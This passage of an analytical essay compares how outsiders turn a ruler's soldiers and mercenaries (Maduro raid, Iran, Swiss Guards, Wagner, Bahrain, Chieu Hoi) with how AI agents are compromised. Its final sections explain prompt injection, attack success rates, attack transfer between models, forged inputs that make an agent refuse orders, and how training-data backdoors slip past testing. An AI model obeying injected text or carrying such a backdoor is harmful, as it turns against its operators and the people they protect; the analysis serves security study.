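General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that months of intelligence work had revealed how Maduro moved, where he lived, what he ate and what pets he had, according to the Boston Globe's *Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" behind the raid. He did not identify the systems the CIA had entered, according to Defense One's *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says*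 (2026). Neither man confirmed a human source in these reports.

The evidence that the CIA had a human source on Maduro comes from unnamed people. L'Orient Today's *CIA source within the Venezuelan government helped locate Maduro* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the CIA had recruited someone in the government who tracked Maduro until moments before his capture. The Fiji Times' *How the US captured Venezuelan President Maduro* reports that two people told Reuters an "asset" close to Maduro was ready to pinpoint his location as the raid unfolded. WGAU's *CIA source inside Maduro's government aided U.S. operation* reports that CBS News also confirmed there was a source, but described this person as one part of an extensive network that included overhead surveillance and intercepted signals. None of these reports explains how or when the CIA recruited the source, or whether the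 $50 million reward played any part.

Three newsrooms reported the same thing, which is good evidence, although they may have spoken to some of the same officials. The public and anonymous accounts are compatible, since information from a hacked phone can confirm an informer's report, and vice versa. But officials have reasons to emphasise either hacking or informers. Ellis, for example, was explaining why the CIA had just raised the status of its cyber centre. Rumours of a mole can hide a technical method and leave the surviving leaders suspicious of one another.

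If the anonymous reports are right, the recruit helped the Americans find Maduro, but there is little sign that Maduro's defenders stood aside. Helicopters came under fire as they approached his compound, one was hit, and about half a dozen American soldiers were injured. Caine described "multiple self defense engagements" during the withdrawal, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). The raid also needed roughly 150 aircraft, some of which destroyed air defences so that the helicopters could get in.

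Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister who had praised Villegas on television, may be an exception. The South China Morning Post's *Before Maduro's capture in Venezuela, US spoke with minister*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says American officials had been talking to him for months. They discussed the sanctions and criminal charges against him, and warned him not to use his forces against the opposition. The raid left Cabello free and his security apparatus largely intact. That is consistent with a bargain to stand aside, but the sources did not describe one, and Reuters could not establish whether he had heeded the warnings.

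The CIA has since used the raid to pressure Cuba. Its director, John Ratcliffe, told Cuban security chiefs in May 2026 to learn from what had happened to Maduro, according to a CIA official whom Castillo cites at second hand. In December he said publicly that the people behind the Maduro operation were now working on Cuba, as Gestión's *Director de la CIA* (2026) reports. Together with the October advertisement, these statements work much as the Taliban's phone calls did, because they raise *p* for every Cuban officer who hears them and give him someone to contact.

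### Recruits inside Iran

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at a meeting in central Tehran. The Irish Times reported that, according to two people familiar with the operation, the CIA had a human source who confirmed the meeting. The CIA declined to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* reports that senior Israeli officials, also anonymous, said more generally that Israel had recruited "regime insiders" as spies.

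Israel tracked Khamenei's bodyguards through Tehran's hacked traffic cameras and compiled files on their addresses, shifts and routes to work, so it apparently did not need to recruit them to find him. During the strike, it disrupted nearby mobile phone towers so that the guards could not receive warnings. Iran had already restricted the guards' phones in 2025, but an Israeli official said this was only a temporary setback, because a guard will check his phone the minute his shift ends.

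It is hard to tell from the outside whether a leak came from a traitor. After Israel struck a meeting of generals in June 2025, an Iranian insider told Middle East Eye that the attackers seemed to have waited for the tenth man to arrive, and called for a serious investigation. Either an informer in the room or a tracked phone could explain the timing.

Some former Iranian officials have alleged Israeli infiltration on the record. Ali Younesi, a former intelligence minister, complained in 2021 that the most radical officers were promoted fastest. He thought that radicals and flatterers were the most likely to accept a foreign offer, according to Israel Hayom (2021). If he is right, a ruler who promotes people for displays of loyalty may be promoting those most open to foreign recruitment. But Younesi also claimed that all the Israeli infiltration had happened after he left office.

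According to JNS's *Ahmadinejad*, former Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad alleged in 2024 that the head of a unit Iran had set up to fight Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was working for Mossad. He said Iran discovered this in 2021.

Two years later, Ahmadinejad became the subject of such a story. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman told a Stanford seminar in May 2026 that Mossad had cultivated Ahmadinejad for years through contacts on his foreign trips and had hoped to install him as a figurehead after the war. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence* (2026), Melman said the plan collapsed when a strike meant to kill only Ahmadinejad's guards wounded him. The New York Times reported that he then became disillusioned and left the secure location where he was staying. His office denies the whole account and calls it "scandalous", according to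 L'Orient Today. DW's *Iran* (2026) treats the reports as part of an information war, and caution is reasonable because both governments gain from particular versions of the story.

If Mossad did recruit Ahmadinejad, it faced a large-scale version of the buyer's problem, which is that a recruit may not keep his side of the deal. The Jerusalem Post asks whether he would have stuck with the plan even if the rest of the war had gone well for Israel. A man put in charge of a country by an outsider has little further need for the outsider's money and can no longer risk looking like its agent.

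Some Iranians fought for Israel in June 2025. According to The Jewish Chronicle, they were dissidents whom Mossad had trained as commandos and who slipped back into Iran just before the attack. Meir Dagan, who ran Mossad from 2002, had favoured recruiting among Iran's ethnic minorities, many of whom opposed the government. These fighters had never been the Iranian government's enforcers, so Mossad did not have to turn them against an employer.

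## Mercenaries and foreign legions: enforcers tied only to their paymaster

A guard hired from abroad has no family or home in the country, so he is less susceptible to the pressures that local ties put on other enforcers. The Taliban put pressure on Afghan soldiers through their mothers and village elders. In Ukraine, some of Russia's agents had reason to stop helping once the information they sold might guide tanks into their own cities.

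### What a ruler gains from foreigners

Barany (2020), in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf*, explains why contract soldiers appeal to the region's monarchies. These soldiers generally have no political aims in the country where they serve and seldom join attempts to overthrow its ruler. They tend to have no social ties to the citizens they may have to suppress, and the ruler can dismiss them without political consequences. In the richest Gulf states, they also do jobs that few citizens want. Outside the Gulf, Grasmeder (2021), in *Leaning on Legionnaires*, finds that states turn to foreigners when they face a severe threat to their territory, political limits on recruiting at home, or both.

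Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator's legionnaires*, tested whether foreign recruits protect dictators, using data on autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.2 percent of country-years. Where foreigners served in the army, the estimated risk was 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the model included. Mass uprisings began in 3.6 percent of country-years, and the estimated risk was about 2.7 points lower with foreign recruits, although the simplest model showed a smaller and statistically insignificant effect. Rulers choose whether to hire foreigners, so some of the difference may have other causes.

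A 1974 rebellion in Uganda shows how foreign commanders can help protect a ruler. Discontented officers rebelled against Idi Amin and captured Kampala, the capital. Amin's personal guard, under a commander from Zaire, and a marine regiment, under a commander from Sudan, stayed loyal and helped defeat the rebels.

These results concern domestic plotters and protesters. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch also made a very preliminary check on removal by foreign intervention and found no link in either direction. We therefore have good reason to think foreign guards are harder for locals to turn, but little evidence about whether they are harder for another state to buy.

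Hiring foreigners can also anger the soldiers a ruler already has. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025), in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, estimate that the risk of mutiny is 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher when a state starts recruiting abroad, though they studied only 43 such starts.

A foreign guard who came for the pay will collect it only while his employer survives, so his loyalty depends on how long he expects the ruler to last. A guard earning $1,000 a month with two years left on his contract would value staying at roughly $21,600 if he thought the ruler had a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, and at $7,200 if he thought the chance was 30 percent. Leaving aside punishment and conscience, an outsider has to offer him more than staying is worth.

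Local hatred of a mercenary can keep the price of bribing him high, however. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch point out that new rulers can easily identify and target foreign soldiers. A guard who expects a mob to kill him whether or not he surrenders gains little from changing sides. In the formula for the Afghan officer, *D*, the extra loss from holding out to the end, would then be close to zero. At even odds that the government will fall, that officer would have left without a bribe, but with *D* at zero he would want $1,100.

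### Machiavelli's case against hired soldiers

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, thought that hired soldiers would ruin any prince who relied on them. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, he argues that mercenaries' only reason to keep the field is "a trifle of stipend", which is too little to make them willing to die for their employer, so they gladly serve in peacetime but run when war comes.

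Machiavelli also argues that an incompetent mercenary captain will lose the war, while a capable one will want power for himself and will either oppress his employer or attack others against his employer's wishes. His best example is Francesco Sforza, whom the Milanese hired to fight Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then allied with them against Milan, and by 1450 he was Duke of Milan. Venice killed another captain, Carmagnola, because it no longer trusted him to fight hard but dared not let him go.

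Machiavelli knew that Venice and Florence had also expanded using mercenaries whose captains never seized power. He attributed Florence's safety from its captains to luck. He said nobody could judge the loyalty of one of them, the Englishman John Hawkwood, because Hawkwood never won. This reasoning makes the theory hard to refute, since any loyal captain can be explained as one who lacked the opportunity to seize power. The historian Wilson argues nearly the opposite from the longer record, that foreign soldiers were integral to the formation of European states.

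Machiavelli's word "mercenary" includes some soldiers whom modern scholars put in a separate category. Escribà-Folch and colleagues reserve the word for fighters outside the formal army. They use "legionnaires" for foreigners who enlist in a state's own forces and serve under its chain of command, such as the Swiss Guards, the French Foreign Legion and Bahrain's foreign soldiers. The Wagner Group was a private force, but most of its men were fighting for their own country.

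### The Swiss Guards at the Tuileries, 1792

On 10 August 1792, about 900 Swiss Guards defended Louis XVI's palace in Paris against a revolutionary crowd and armed volunteers from the provinces. French National Guards were supposed to help them, but many joined the attackers. The king had left early that morning to take refuge with the Legislative Assembly nearby.

The Swiss therefore had good reason to think their employer was finished. The attackers urged them to change sides, with one of the attackers' leaders, an Alsatian, making the appeal in German. Some guards threw cartridges out of the windows as a sign of peace, but they would not give up their weapons. After the shooting began, they drove the crowd back from the palace. Then they received a handwritten order from the king to lay down their arms and return to barracks. Most obeyed as best they could. Around 600 died, many of them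 after surrendering.

Machiavelli's prediction about pay fails here. The French Guards, a royal regiment of Frenchmen with families and friends in Paris, had joined the attack on the Bastille in 1789, while the Swiss stayed at their posts. The Swiss served under agreements between the crown and their cantons, which made a living from supplying soldiers, so desertion would have damaged a reputation their countrymen depended on. But pay still mattered to Swiss soldiers, and another Swiss regiment in French service had mutinied at Nancy in 1790 because its officers were withholding money.

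The attackers could not persuade the guards to change sides, but the guards gave up their weapons within minutes of receiving a note from the king. He appears to have written it to stop the bloodshed. The guards would probably also have obeyed if the revolutionaries had forced him to write the note or had forged it well.

### The Legion in Algiers, 1961

The 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment betrayed its government without being bribed. In April 1961 four retired French generals tried to seize power in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. One of them, Maurice Challe, won over the regiment's acting commander, Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc. The regiment drove into Algiers at night and captured the city's main government buildings.

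Many of the men were Germans or other foreigners with little stake in whether Algeria stayed French, but their officers, who were mostly French, cared a great deal. By persuading one major, Challe gained a regiment of about a thousand men who were used to obeying their officers. The soldiers' lack of local ties did not protect de Gaulle, because he could control them only through the officers who had just rebelled.

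French conscripts did much to defeat the putsch. They had families in France and expected to go home. After de Gaulle broadcast an order to disobey the generals, many conscripts refused to cooperate. The putsch collapsed within five days, and de Gaulle's government disbanded the regiment and put Saint Marc on trial.

Algeria's independence movement, meanwhile, turned legionnaires by offering them a way home. A German supporter in Morocco ran a repatriation service for deserters, which claimed to have sent thousands back. A young German who regretted his contract may have found this more appealing than a bribe he could only spend in Algeria.

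### Wagner's march on Moscow, 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin comes closest to Machiavelli's capable captain. His Wagner Group, which fought for Russia in Ukraine, was made up largely of Russians, many recruited from prisons. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have taken Wagner away from Prigozhin. He refused. On 24 June his men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, met little resistance, and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several Russian aircraft on the way. Prigozhin turned back that evening after the president of Belarus brokered a deal that let him leave Russia.

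After the Wagner mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said that the state had spent about 86 billion roubles, then roughly $1 billion, on the group's pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. The mutineers were therefore marching against the government that funded their wages, but they saw Prigozhin as their paymaster because he had hired them and the money came through him. A ruler who pays soldiers through a contractor may secure only the contractor's loyalty, and only for as long as it suits the contractor.

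Ukraine was the outsider with the most obvious reason to buy Prigozhin's help. According to leaked American intelligence documents, he offered in January 2023 to reveal Russian troop positions if Ukraine withdrew from the area around Bakhmut. The Ukrainians reportedly refused because they did not trust him, and Prigozhin denied making the offer.

After the mutiny, Putin met Wagner's commanders and offered to let them keep serving under another of their own officers instead of Prigozhin. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. Western officials suspected the Kremlin, which denied involvement. If they were right, Putin had a mercenary captain killed, as Venice had done with Carmagnola.

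### Bahrain's recruits

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, and most Bahraini citizens are Shia. *Sectarian Discrimination and Extremism in Bahrain's Security Forces* (2017), a report by ADHRB, a group that campaigns against the government's abuses, cites a leaked American cable in which the king explained his recruitment policy. He said that as long as Iran's leader held the title of commander in chief, Bahrain had to worry about the loyalty of Shia with ties to Iran. The security forces hire few Shia and recruit Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Yemen and Syria. Barany puts the number of Pakistanis in the forces at 10,000.

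During Bahrain's 2011 uprising, the government mainly used Pakistanis against the protesters, according to Barany. ADHRB reports that the government hired more than 2,500 former Pakistani soldiers between March and May of that year. The Fauji Foundation, a conglomerate close to Pakistan's military, handled the recruitment in Pakistan, according to Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown* (2011). The monarchy's survival can't be credited to its foreign recruits alone, because troops from neighbouring Gulf states had also entered the country (al-Shehabi 2011).

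The protesters had little chance of winning these men over. Many Pakistanis spoke only basic Arabic and lived in separate compounds. TIME reported that Bahrainis had firebombed some foreign security personnel and that a crowd had dragged one from his car, apparently to lynch him. Such attacks give foreign guards another reason to want their employer to stay in power.

Besides paying wages, the government rewards loyal recruits with housing and citizenship. It can deport the rest, as it did with 180 Pakistanis in 2013 for breaches of discipline. ADHRB also says that about a dozen military intelligence agents watch each army unit. Citizenship ties a recruit more closely to the ruler who granted it, but over time he also gains neighbours and children in the country, the attachments the king was trying to avoid.

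Bahrain's fears in 2026 are still about its own citizens. In April the government revoked the nationality of 69 Shia of Iranian heritage, including infants, according to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026). Azhari (2026) reports in *Iran war spurs crackdown on clerics in tiny Gulf state Bahrain* that the government has since arrested clerics, and that the head of public security told Reuters the country faces an ideology demanding obedience to Iran's leaders above Bahrain's own.

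Pakistan may have the best chance of any outsider of turning Bahrain's Pakistani enforcers, since many of them served in its army and still have families there. It has more direct control over the troops it sends to Saudi Arabia. Pakistan's parliament voted in 2015 to stay out of the Saudi-led war in Yemen. *Analysis-As Munir's military takes on Gulf role, Pakistan's parliament is not involved* (Shahid, 2026) reports that Pakistan agreed in October 2026 to send more forces to the kingdom without a parliamentary vote. But its foreign ministry said the forces would only defend Saudi territory and would not cross the border to attack Yemen's Houthis, according to Naharnet's *Pakistan has 'substantial' forces deployed in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

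In *The Prince*, Machiavelli argues that borrowed troops of this kind, which he calls auxiliaries, are more dangerous than mercenaries. He reasons that mercenaries who win a war still need time to organise against their employer, whereas auxiliaries are already united and obey someone else. The buyer of a fleet of machines is in a similar position if the maker keeps the power to update or disable it.

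### Stealing control instead of outbidding

If a ruler replaces his foreign guards with armed drones, the drones will obey anyone who presents valid credentials, such as a password or a cryptographic key. An outsider can't gain control of them by offering more money, but one who steals the credentials can command them as the ruler does.

If the ruler doubles the wages of the guard on $1,000 a month, an outsider has to offer twice as much to bribe him. Doubling the number of drones doesn't make the key that controls them any harder to steal, and it gives a thief twice as many drones. A guard also becomes cheaper to bribe as his employer's chances of staying in power worsen, whereas a well-protected key is about as hard to steal when rebels reach the capital as it was a year earlier. But the people who hold the key also have their own prospects to consider, so an outsider may still get it with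 an ordinary bribe.

The Swiss Guards and the parachute regiment were somewhat like machines, in that they could be controlled through their chain of command. A valid order disarmed the Swiss after persuasion had failed, and Challe gained the parachutists through the major who commanded them. Removing a soldier's local ties makes him more dependent on his chain of command, which helps the ruler only while the ruler controls that chain.

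Even so, soldiers differ from drones in ways that affect what an outsider can get them to do. Mercenaries need future employers, and a company known for selling out its clients will struggle to find them. This restrains them least when the prize is large enough to retire on, as Milan was for Sforza. Mercenaries also fear death, which can make them desert a losing employer but also makes them hesitate to join an outsider's risky plan. A drone with a hijacked control link will fly a mission that any hired pilot would refuse.

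Hired men can also refuse orders from their rightful employer. Former detainees in Bahrain, cited by ADHRB, said Yemeni guards had helped some of them avoid torture. According to another account, Pakistani guards would not torture prisoners unless a Bahraini supervisor was in the room. Engineers could program a machine to reject certain orders too, but anyone who gained control of its software could remove the restriction.

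## Appeals to soldiers and hostile instructions to AI agents

Most soldiers and police come from the same country as the people they face, so those people can try to win them over by talking. Bahrain's protesters, however, could hardly talk to the Pakistani recruits policing them.

### Contact with the crowd

Fraternization is friendly contact between soldiers and the people their government has sent them to control. In Iran in 1978, for example, protesters put flowers in soldiers' rifle barrels. A soldier who has talked to people in a crowd may find it harder to shoot at them. If he sees his comrades being friendly too, he learns that they may not obey an order to fire.

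The Iranian army abandoned the Shah in 1979 only partly because of fraternization. Rezaei (2026), in *Trump Calls for Defections in Iran*, also points to widespread strikes, the Shah's departure on 16 January and the return of the revolution's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini. Before he left, the Shah had told the army not to shed the people's blood.

Soldiers also need to believe that the other side will spare them. Mohsen Sazegara, a former senior Iranian official who became a dissident, told Rezaei that the Shah's forces had safe passage during the revolution but that the generals were later executed. An Iranian officer who remembers this has good reason to doubt an amnesty. In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the men who took part now have more to fear from a new government.

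### Leaflets and amnesty in Vietnam

South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, which began in 1963 with American support, tried to persuade fighters in the jungle, mainly the Viet Cong, to defect. The Viet Cong were communist insurgents, not a government's enforcers, but their commanders also had to keep armed men loyal. Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, counts more than 194,000 defectors.

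Aircraft dropped 713 million leaflets in March 1969 alone. The best-known leaflet was a safe-conduct pass, though people could defect without one. Defectors spent 45 to 60 days at a reception centre, where they answered questions, attended political lectures and could take job training. They left with a six-month deferment from military service.

Many men kept a leaflet but went on fighting. After one battle, troops found leaflets on 90 percent of the dead, wounded and captured Viet Cong they could search. *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection* (Goure, 1968) analysed interviews with 125 defectors. They most often said they had defected because of personal hardship, followed by fear of being killed. They had delayed because the Viet Cong watched them and because they feared how the government would treat them.

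Defections also depended on who seemed to be winning. According to Koch, the monthly number of defectors fell from 1,700 in May 1963 to under 100 in November, when a coup overthrew South Vietnam's president. It was 2,917 in January 1967 but only 763 in February 1968, during the Viet Cong's Tet Offensive. In terms of the formula used for the Afghan officer, these events lowered *p*, which here is a Viet Cong fighter's estimate of the chance that his own side would lose.

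The government did not always keep its promises. In November 1964 about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in one province, where local officials had never heard of the leaflet campaign and had no food or housing ready. Most of the men left within a week.

Koch puts the cost at $14 per defector for 1963–65 and $350 by 1969. Dividing her annual totals for the programme's cost by the number of defectors gives higher figures for some years, in dollars of the time:

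| Year | Defectors | Programme cost | Cost per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 27,178 | $9.9 million | $364 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | $22.9 million | $1,260 |
| 1969 | 47,023 | $28.5 million | $606 |
| 1970 | 32,661 | $12.9 million | $395 |

The true cost per defector was probably higher, because the count includes people who had not really defected. American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine. Some men went home, were forced back into the Viet Cong and defected again. The 1971 total of 20,244 includes 2,741 prisoners of war whom the government had reclassified.

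The count for 1969, the record year, is especially doubtful. The government was paying rewards to anyone who persuaded a fighter to defect, and three-quarters of the defectors in the first half of the year came in under this scheme. Staff at the centres offered to split the reward with men who had come in on their own, and the government ended the scheme that summer. If half of that year's defectors were false, each genuine one cost about $1,200.

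Some defectors were very useful. One revealed the Viet Cong's plans for an attack in May 1968, and more than 2,500 were serving as scouts at the programme's peak in 1970. But the Viet Cong could send men to pose as defectors. In 1971 the Viet Cong overran 31 militia outposts, up from nine in the same period of 1970, and Koch reports signs that false defectors in the militias helped them.

### Ukraine's surrender line

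Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project lets Russian soldiers arrange their surrender in advance, so they know whom to approach and where. In Kupiansk, one infantryman contacted the project's chatbot, and Ukrainian troops then captured him and two others, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk*. Ukraine records such men as ordinary prisoners. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says this protects their families from persecution and lets them keep receiving Russian state payments. In the Afghan model's terms, recording them this way lowers *F*, the punishment for switching sides.

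In nearly three years the project received over 47,000 applications, but only a little over 400 men, less than 1 percent of that number, surrendered through it. About half of them surrendered in the first year, when another 1,072 were waiting to cross, according to Ukrinform's *Over 200 Russian soldiers surrender to Ukraine*. Some applicants may never have reached the front, and others may have been Russian agents testing the project. Even a sincere applicant has to get away from his own unit and cross a battlefield alive.

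The project has also published statistics on all the Russians Ukraine has captured, more than 10,000 by the end of 2025 (ArmyInform, 2025). Most of them did not surrender through the project, though its advertising may have encouraged some to give up when Ukrainian troops reached them. All these figures come from Ukrainian authorities, who want surrender to look common and safe.

### The hijacked prayer app

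On 28 February 2026, shortly after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, hackers sent alerts through BadeSaba, an Iranian prayer app, urging soldiers to defect. Gerut (2026) reports that the app has had more than 5 million downloads, while Olejnik (2026), in *Information warfare in Iran*, reports 37 million installs. Olejnik says the alerts began at 9:52 a.m. and continued for half an hour. They promised amnesty to soldiers who laid down their weapons. One said, "Do not sacrifice your lives for a regime that has already fallen", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

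Olejnik thinks such alerts deliver a message more effectively than leaflets, and that the hackers had probably been inside the app's systems for weeks or months. According to dev.ua, a security researcher told Reuters that the app was a smart target because government supporters use it. The Wall Street Journal attributed the hack to Israel, but nobody had claimed responsibility by early March, when the security expert Bruce Schneier judged it most likely a government operation (Schneier, 2026, *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*).

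There is no good evidence that the alerts caused anyone to defect. Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, found no credible reports in March of significant defections from the Revolutionary Guards or the military leadership. The Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors* counts five high-level defectors during the wider crisis: four diplomats and an interior ministry official. Two of the diplomats had left in January, before the war.

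Lower-ranking men may have deserted in larger numbers. Iran International's *Signs of Iranian forces failing to report for duty* (2026) cites a report in The Economist, based on Israeli intelligence sources, that soldiers, police and Guards were not turning up for work. American officials made similar claims, and both Israel and the United States had an interest in making Iran's forces look weak. The Washington Institute says late pay contributed to some departures and some men reportedly went home to be with their families. Bombing gave them another reason to leave, so even confirmed desertions would not show that the alerts had worked.

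The alerts also gave soldiers no practical way to surrender. The political scientist Mehrzad Boroujerdi told Rezaei that it wasn't clear whom a soldier should join or where he should hand over his weapon. Soldiers could not easily ask because the internet was shut down, and they could see that the government had not fallen.

### How outside text can command an agent

A soldier who reads an enemy leaflet knows that it isn't an order from his commander. A language-model agent can mistake outside text for its owner's instructions because both reach it in a single prompt. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Developers train models to obey only legitimate instructions, but the training is imperfect.

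Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own rules through the requests a user types. To jailbreak a police agent, an outsider would need access to its controls, or an insider who had it. Prompt injection might require only a message to the police tip line, if the agent reads the tips.

The planted text need not take effect at once. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, describes attacks that remain in an agent's stored memory until a later session, or spread from one agent to another. The sources propose many safeguards, but of 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack it is meant to counter, researchers had directly tested only 278.

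### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest of the recent tests, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered office-style tasks, coding and operating a computer screen. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply.

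Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. But they succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so attackers may never succeed at some tasks, however many times they try.

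Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to discover or guess both.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found a higher average success rate for attacks, 19.6 percent. The rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 and only 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, so their rates are not directly comparable. Neither tested an agent doing police or military work, and developers have since released stronger models than those in the competition.

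### Persuading a soldier and injecting an agent

The appeals to soldiers relied on things the soldiers cared about, such as staying alive and seeing their families, but prompt injection doesn't require the agent to want anything. It is more like forging the king's note to the Swiss Guards than bribing them.

A soldier can report an attempt to recruit him, or pretend to accept and set a trap. Developers can train an agent to warn its user about a suspicious instruction, but an agent that has followed one may hide this from the user, as the competition required. The attack still leaves evidence in the planted text and the agent's logs, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that the logs are often too long for people to inspect effectively.

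Attackers can practice on machines far more easily than on people. Chieu Hoi's staff had former insurgents write leaflets and also tested them, but they could not try a hundred versions on the same guerrilla without the earlier ones affecting his response to the later ones. Anyone with access to a copy of a model can run and automate such tests, resetting the model after each one. The security firm Gray Swan has trained an AI attacker on Claude models and used it to test a different model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

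A government could keep its model private so that attackers cannot practise on it, but attacks developed on other models might still work. In Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. A private model is therefore at greatest risk if it is weaker than the public models attackers can practise on.

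An attack that works on one copof a model may not work on all the others. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, the attacks worked again at least half the time against the more robust models. At a 50 percent rate, planted text read by a hundred copies in similar circumstances would compromise about fifty of them. A leaflet also reaches many soldiers at once, but each has his own reasons for staying or leaving, and his decision can then influence the others, as it did in Afghanistan.

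Defection usually lasts longer than prompt injection. The Viet Cong punished defectors with death, so few could safely return. Koch says there is no record of any defector rejoining them during the Tet Offensive. An injected instruction normally affects only the current task, unless the agent saves it in memory. Poisoned training data can alter the model itself. But a short compromise is enough if the outsider only needs the agent to open a gate or delete a name from a watch list.

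### When refusal is part of the design

An agent can disobey its commander without having been turned. Suppose a police commander orders an agent to send armed drones against a peaceful crowd, and the agent refuses because protesters have sent it a court ruling that forbids this. If the ruling is genuine and the government built the agent to refuse unlawful orders, the agent is working as designed. Similarly, Iranian soldiers who held their fire after the Shah left in 1979 were following his last instructions.

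If the protesters forged the ruling, they have turned the agent, because it would have obeyed its orders without the forgery. A government can reduce this risk by having the agent accept rulings only through a channel the courts control. The government could also remove the agent's ability to refuse orders, but then a genuine ruling would not stop an unlawful attack, and an outsider who gained command of the drones would face one less obstacle.

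## Backdoors and poisoned training data

An outsider can poison a model's training data years before the machine running the model enters service, and the effect can last far longer than that of a prompt injection.

### From a planted example to a compromised fleet

Suppose a police force orders cameras that recognise wanted people, and a foreign intelligence service wants its officers to walk past the cameras unrecognised. The service gets harmful examples into the photographs used to train the maker's model. Each example pairs a visual feature, called the trigger, with a wrong answer that suits the service.

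Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its errors on all the examples, whether or not they were planted. It reduces the errors on the planted examples by linking the trigger to the wrong answer. The model still learns to recognise everyone else from the genuine examples, which are far more numerous.

The maker then tests the model on photographs it kept out of training. If the trigger turns up in one ordinary photograph in a million, a test on 100,000 photographs has only about a 10 percent chance of including it, and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake. The model passes, and the maker copies it to every camera. Because the copies are identical, each camera that sees a foreign officer display the trigger is likely to fail in the same way. If the trigger is a date rather than something a camera has to see, such as a badge, the whole fleet can fail on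 the same day.

The damage can also spread beyond one fleet. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Israeli research institute INSS, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. A backdoor in the public model could then end up in classified systems whose own data is clean. Buying from several providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, gives less protection if the providers all started from the same public model.

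### The 250-document study

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published what was then the largest experiment on such poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many harmful documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text taken largely from the public web.

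Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

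In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. The study's figures for document length and training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), show how much this assumption matters.

| Model size | Training text | Documents in a 0.1% share | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 250 |
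| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

The number of poisoned documents attackers need hardly changes as training sets grow, so a larger set gives them more places to put the same few documents. If they needed a fixed share of the data instead, larger training sets would help protect larger models. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, using a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

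In its own summary of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular document into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer instead of adding more pages. An outsider also cannot see how many documents get past the developer's filters. If only 125 of 250 did, that would be close to the number that failed in the study.

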